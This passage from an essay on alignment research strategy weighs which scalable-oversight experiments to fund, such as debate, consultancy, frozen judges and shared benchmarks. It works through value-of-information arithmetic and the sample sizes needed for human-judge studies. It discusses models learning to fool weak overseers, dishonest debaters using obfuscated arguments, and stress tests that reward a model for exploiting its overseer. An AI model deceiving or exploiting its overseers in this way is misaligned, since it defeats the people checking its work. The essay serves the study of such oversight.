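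Some research with people is still as valuable as before. People will probably review the first automated researchers' work, and human abilities won't double every few months. Irving and Askell's point that findings about judges outlast findings about algorithms still holds, provided the study examines the judges' own mistakes and not their response to one generation of debaters. The useful questions have also become more specific. It would now be more useful to learn whether a reviewer can spot a flawed conclusion in an agent's research paper than whether a debate helps someone answer questions about a short story.

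Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments of this kind. Some are sandwiching experiments in which non-experts judge research with AI help and experts provide the correct verdict. Others use finished research projects too recent to be in the model's training data, so the experimenters know the outcome but the model does not. In another, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with help from other agents. A team could run small versions of these in weeks, with volunteers from a single research group.

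Short timelines also favour a more modest target for oversight. Carlsmith argues that people only need to be able to evaluate research at the level of top human experts, because they can then use AI to work on the harder problem of supervising superintelligence. By this standard, a protocol that stops working far above human level could still be very useful, and there is less reason to wait for a proof that covers arbitrarily capable systems. Leike made a similar point about debate in 2023.

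The modest target is enough only if systems stay near that level long enough to do the work. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts allow for a gap of less than a year between a superhuman AI researcher and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. If the gap is a few months, automated researchers might produce an oversight method for their successors, but people would have little time to check it. That would strengthen Resolution's case for studying more capable systems theoretically before they exist, although theorists would have very little time too.

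A third response is to work directly on current models, as DeepMind's newer group does, because the first automated researchers may closely resemble them. Anthropic's studies give mixed evidence on whether improvements carry over from one model to another. Training methods from the August study worked on models several times larger, but even those were small by current standards. The April method produced no clear benefit on Claude Sonnet 4.

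Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for a more drastic response, an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown. Oversight experiments could also inform that decision. Carlsmith notes that automated alignment research is useful for producing evidence of danger even when it finds no solution. If good reviewers repeatedly approved research containing planted errors, a company would have reason not to rely on its agents yet, and that would matter far more than which grant to fund next.

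### The assumptions behind these conclusions

People can accept the same forecast for automated researchers and still disagree about priorities. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's assessment strongly supports the claim that AI will soon automate AI research. He thinks it only moderately supports the further claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow things down.

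If AI automates research but timelines are not short, people would have some years to learn how to supervise automated researchers. Longer human studies would regain much of their value, and teams could repeat them on the systems that matter. If AI automates research and timelines are short, research that takes more than a few months will probably influence only the first handover of work to AI, and most of what happens afterward will depend on how well that handover goes.

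The case for working on current models depends more on how much training methods change than on when superhuman AI arrives. A superhuman AI researcher that arrives in 2030 through small improvements to today's training methods might have more in common with current models than one that arrives in 2027 through a new method. Short timelines make similarity more likely because methods have less time to change, but they do not guarantee it, especially if AI is speeding up the search for new methods.

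Another assumption is that important alignment work will remain hard to measure. If people can reliably score most of it, agents can do it cheaply, so the field will mainly need more benchmarks and computing power, and oversight protocols will matter less. If they can't, more agents will mostly produce more research that nobody knows how to judge, and oversight will become the bottleneck. METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations suggests that the second case is closer to the current situation.

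Funders can reasonably postpone experiments that need only computing power and an existing answer key, because agents may make these much cheaper in a year. The prospect of cheaper experiments is a poor reason to delay work that agents can't speed up, such as recruiting experts, recording their judgements and finding research problems with known outcomes. Agents will need those judgements and problems before they can test a protocol on realistic research. Waiting also assumes that companies will give safety researchers enough of their automated labour, and Cotra doubts that they will.

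## Choosing which oversight experiments to run now

Automation has made some experiments cheap, but even a cheap experiment wastes money if its result would not affect what anyone does next. The value of information is the expected gain from being able to change a decision after seeing a result, so even an interesting result has no value for a decision it could not change.

### What a test is worth to a funder

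Suppose a research programme costs 10 units and returns 20 if its idea works and nothing otherwise, and the funder thinks there is a 40% chance that it works. These numbers and the error rates below are illustrative. Without a test, the expected profit is 0.40 × 20 − 10 = −2, so the funder would turn the programme down and make zero profit.

Now suppose the funder can first buy a test that detects a working idea 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance that the idea works and passes is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the chance that it doesn't work but passes anyway is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If the funder pays for the programme only after a pass, it pays 35% of the time and collects the return 32% of the time:

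0.32 × 20 − 0.35 × 10 = 2.9

The test is therefore worth about 2.9 units, before subtracting its cost. A perfect test would be worth 0.40 × (20 − 10) = 4 units.

| Situation | Calculation | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound test, no delay | 0.32 × 20 − 0.35 × 10 | 2.9 |
| Even chance that the implementation is inadequate | 0.16 × 20 − 0.19 × 10 | 1.3 |
| Sound test, but delay lowers the return from 20 to 14 | 0.32 × 14 − 0.35 × 10 | 1.0 |
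| Both problems | 0.16 × 14 − 0.19 × 10 | 0.3 |

The second row assumes that an inadequate test never detects a working idea, which halves the detection rate. If such a test still passes 5% of working ideas by luck, as in the earlier calculation for null results, the value becomes 1.4.

A test that costs half a unit is worth buying in the first three rows but not in the last. Making sure the implementation is sound raises the test's value from 1.3 to 2.9, so the funder could spend up to 1.6 units on pilots and positive controls, provided they cause no delay.

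If success returned 100 units instead of 20, the funder would pay for the programme without a test. A null result would lower the chance of success to about 12%, but the expected return would still be about 12 units, more than the cost of 10, so the test would not change the decision. Donors who back long shots are often in this position. A test of how to spend the money will usually be more useful to them than a test of whether to spend it.

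The calculation leaves out the skills and software that a team gains from an experiment, since almost any experiment provides some.

### Five candidates

| Experiment | Decision it could change | Likely cost | Result that would count against the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges compared with simple deference | Whether to expand work that relies on people judging debates | A few thousand dollars with online participants, far more with experts | People catch no more of the adviser's errors than they do when simply given its answer |
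| A judge trained on some tasks and frozen for a new one | Whether to extend debate to work without an answer key | Training runs for the judge and for debaters on each new task | The judge does well on familiar tasks but gains nothing from debates on new ones |
| Debate used as a training signal | Whether a developer should train models this way | About $500 a question for a proxy, much more for full training | The model ends up no more accurate, and declines as soon, as one trained on the judge's verdicts alone |
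| The overseen model rewarded for exploiting its overseer | Whether to rely on the method with a model nobody trusts | Repeated training runs, cheapest on small models | The method gives way as easily as ordinary supervision |
| Shared benchmarks | Which protocols to keep funding | Little computing, many hours of expert work | A protocol favours honesty no more than an unaided judge does |

The human experiment is the cheapest way to test a widely shared assumption. Recchia and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which everyone got open consultancy and some people got further help, but they used a much older model. Carro and colleagues have since released the data and code for their debates on little-known technologies. Another team could show those debates to one group and give a second group the answer the debating model would have chosen itself. Many of the questions may be too easy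 for that model, so the team would also need some that it gets wrong.

Online participants are inexpensive. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid people $4.50 to judge one debate in about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. The 400 people who finished cost at most $2,000 before any platform fees. A study of this size costs little compared with a programme that employs several researchers for years.

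The team should report results separately for the questions where the adviser is wrong, because a judge who blindly trusts a mostly truthful model does well on average. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school maths problems, it chose correctly more than 90% of the time.

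The second experiment comes from the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The researchers use the new task's answers only for scoring, never for training the judge. This is closer to real use than most debate experiments, because a developer supervising unanswered questions has no answers to train the judge on. The frozen judge might already know some of the answers, so the researchers would need a second judge that sees the new questions but not the debates. They should also use several new tasks, because a failure on one could be due to something peculiar to that task.

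One encouraging result already suggests that debate can work as a training signal. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic kept a model from learning to fool its judge in training on maths problems. The model took longer to reach its best accuracy, because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. They also found a benefit of rebuttals that tests of verdicts had missed. A rebuttal gave no advantage with the ordinary judge, but when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to short replies, adding a rebuttal brought the solver's accuracy almost back to the level it had reached with the ordinary judge and a single critique. The case against spending on longer debates therefore applies to improving verdicts, but may not apply to training under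 a weak judge.

Researchers can test some of this without training anything. For each question, Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The group then calculated which solutions would survive if each side kept its most successful arguments. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500, plus $3 for judging, so the 28 questions in the group's main experiment would cost roughly $14,000. The group treats success in this test as necessary but not sufficient for success in real training. It also argues that if debate training can't help on checkable tasks, it almost certainly won't help on harder ones. The test is a good cheap first step because a failure would be more informative than a success.

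A funder could pay to settle one disagreement between the two groups. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Arcadia found that strengthening the critic made no clear difference. The most likely explanation is that Arcadia's method chooses among arguments for one question at a time, so the solver can't learn a trick that a fixed critic would miss on every question. Comparing a training run that uses a fixed critic with one that uses a learning critic, on the same models and tasks, would test this directly. If the fixed critic did as well, developers could save much of the cost, and the claim that debate needs two competing learners would be much weaker.

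Most of these experiments assume that the overseen model is only trying to win. In a harsher test, researchers reward the model specifically for work that its weak overseer rates highly but a better-informed overseer would rate lower, starting with a small reward and increasing it. They measure how large the reward must be before the two overseers' ratings diverge, and whether the protocol withstands a larger reward than ordinary supervision does. In what they called a relatively mild stress test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but it soon learned during training to ignore the instruction because right answers still earned more reward. The harsher test needs a reliable, better-informed overseer throughout training, so for now it is practical mainly on tasks whose answers can be checked. A good result would show only that this particular model, with that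 amount of training, did not find a way to fool the weak overseer.

Shared benchmarks would let funders compare protocols that different teams have tested in different ways. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure called the agent score difference. An AI argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another, and the experimenter records the probability that the judge gives to the AI's answer each time:

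agent score difference = log(p when arguing for the truth) − log(p when arguing for the falsehood)

If the judge gives a probability of 0.8 to the honest case and 0.6 to the dishonest one, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero, as it should be for a judge who believes everything. In a small demonstration with 100 school maths problems and one judge model, debate scored highest, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The measure requires questions with known answers and assumes that a model told to lie behaves like one that has learned to.

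AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists data that researchers still lack. AISI wants a set of questions on which a dishonest debater can succeed with an obfuscated argument, and tests in which the judge sees only some of an agent's actions. It also wants a benchmark for research advice whose scores don't simply rise as models become more capable, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from better oversight. Experts would have to write much of this material, so it will take time no matter how cheap computing becomes.

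The comparison with deference should probably come first, because it costs little and a bad result could halt much larger spending. Groups with enough computing power should do the paired training runs with fixed and learning critics next. Work on the obfuscated-argument questions should also start now, because later tests of debate will be much less convincing without them.

Funders should not yet leave this ranking to AI agents. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose 415 small experiments, rank them and forecast the results. The agents' top choice was the experiment that other models later valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. But there was no evidence that the top choice was better than the experiment the agent had written down first.

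### How reliable should a human judge be?

In her 2025 comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Beth Barnes asked for new human studies with well-trained, deeply engaged judges, where the test of success is "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability". She objected to testing for a statistically significant lead over a baseline because that requires so many examples that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

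Geoffrey Irving largely agreed and said he had made the same point to Jacob Pfau a few weeks earlier, because the high standard set Barnes's experiments apart from some of those that followed. He suggested that Barnes and Pfau discuss it in detail, since UK AISI hoped to see more human studies and needed to get the design right. Pfau commented on a different uncertainty. He expected models to carry over useful behaviour from checkable tasks to looser ones, and thought the practical value of debate depended on how many resources it would take to make this transfer more reliable.

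The same experiment can pass one standard and fail the other. In Carro and colleagues' study, people's accuracy rose to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). But the result clearly failed Barnes's standard, since judges still got more than four in ten questions wrong. Even a weighted vote, the best way of combining several judges, reached only 65.3% accuracy.

Barnes is right about the numbers that a significant gain requires. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly this many independent judgements:

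n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% requires about 350 judgements per group, and detecting a rise from 60% to 65% requires about 1,470. At $5 per judgement, the two groups together would cost about $3,500 in the first case and $14,700 in the second. If a judge and two debaters instead spent five hours each on a question, at $50 an hour per person, $14,700 would pay for about 20 debates.

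Twenty debates can be enough to refute a claim of very high reliability, but not to establish one. If a protocol were 99% reliable, judges would get three or more of the 20 wrong in only about one in 1,000 such studies. But even if they got all 20 right, a team could rule out only a true accuracy below about 86%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out anything below 95% would take 59 correct verdicts in a row, and ruling out anything below 99% would take 299.

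Depth has another advantage not included in these calculations. Barnes and Christiano had a small group take part in many debates, so the debaters had time to discover what worked and the researchers could see why a judge had gone wrong. Neither is possible with online participants who each judge a single debate. But repeated debates among the same few people are not independent, so they give a poor estimate of how other judges would do.

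Even a large sample can be too small to answer a detailed question. With 369 people, Liu and colleagues showed that four styles of argument shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Finding out which style to guard against would require a much larger study or a closer look at fewer debates.

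The standard should depend on the decision. A team choosing between two versions of a protocol needs to know which does better, and a broad comparison can show this. A company deciding whether to trust the protocol with work nobody can check needs to know how often it fails, so a significant lead over a weak baseline is of little use. For a new protocol, it makes sense to start with a few deep debates, because they can expose a serious flaw before anyone pays for hundreds of judgements. If they reveal no serious flaw, a broad study can estimate the protocol's error rate, with the judges' training and the time per question kept as close as possible to real use.

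### Conditions for expanding and stopping

Before an experiment starts, a funder should write down what it will do in response to each possible result. It can base the threshold for going ahead on the programme's break-even point. In the worked example, that point is a 50% chance of success, so the funder needs evidence strong enough to raise its estimate from 40% to above 50%. A pass on the sound test raises the estimate to 0.32 / 0.35, or about 91%, so a weaker or noisier result could also justify going ahead.

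A study of debate training on three new tasks might use the following conditions, with invented numbers. The funder expands the programme if, on at least two tasks, debate closes at least 30% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers, and accuracy stays within a point of its peak. The funder stops the programme if the results rule out a gain of more than 10% on all three tasks and the experiment has passed the checks needed for a null result to count. Any other result leads to one more run, with a fixed budget, a deadline and a change the team named in advance. Someone other than the protocol's inventors decides whether the team has met the conditions.

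The middle category matters because a single cut-off can treat similar evidence very differently. In Kanke's study, four experiments tested the same idea, and all three AI reviewers read every result as support for it. Three of the experiments had a threshold of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of eight and failed. The reviewers judged half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold to be informative anyway, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and 20% of those that passed to be inconclusive. These judgements came from models and were not compared with human ones, but they suggest that a funder should ask for the effect size and its margin of error as well as a pass or fail.

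A more basic objection is that fixed rules suit immature research badly. Early experiments often show that the team was asking the wrong question. The OpenAI group, for example, abandoned its original plan and kept rewriting the debate rules. A rule to stop when judges' accuracy fell short would probably have ended the project before anyone understood obfuscated arguments. Strict targets also give researchers a reason to choose easy tasks, or to keep refining a protocol they know is flawed because changing it would break the agreement.

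This is a good argument against setting accuracy targets for exploratory work, but a weaker one against other limits, because a funder can fix the time and money for exploration without requiring a particular result. During that period the team can change its protocol, tasks and questions as often as it likes. At the end it should produce either a specific failure that others can study or a test, with thresholds, that it would accept as fair. The team can still amend those thresholds later if it explains why in writing before seeing the new data. If it has used up the exploratory budget and still can't name a result that would count against its idea, the funder should pause the work.
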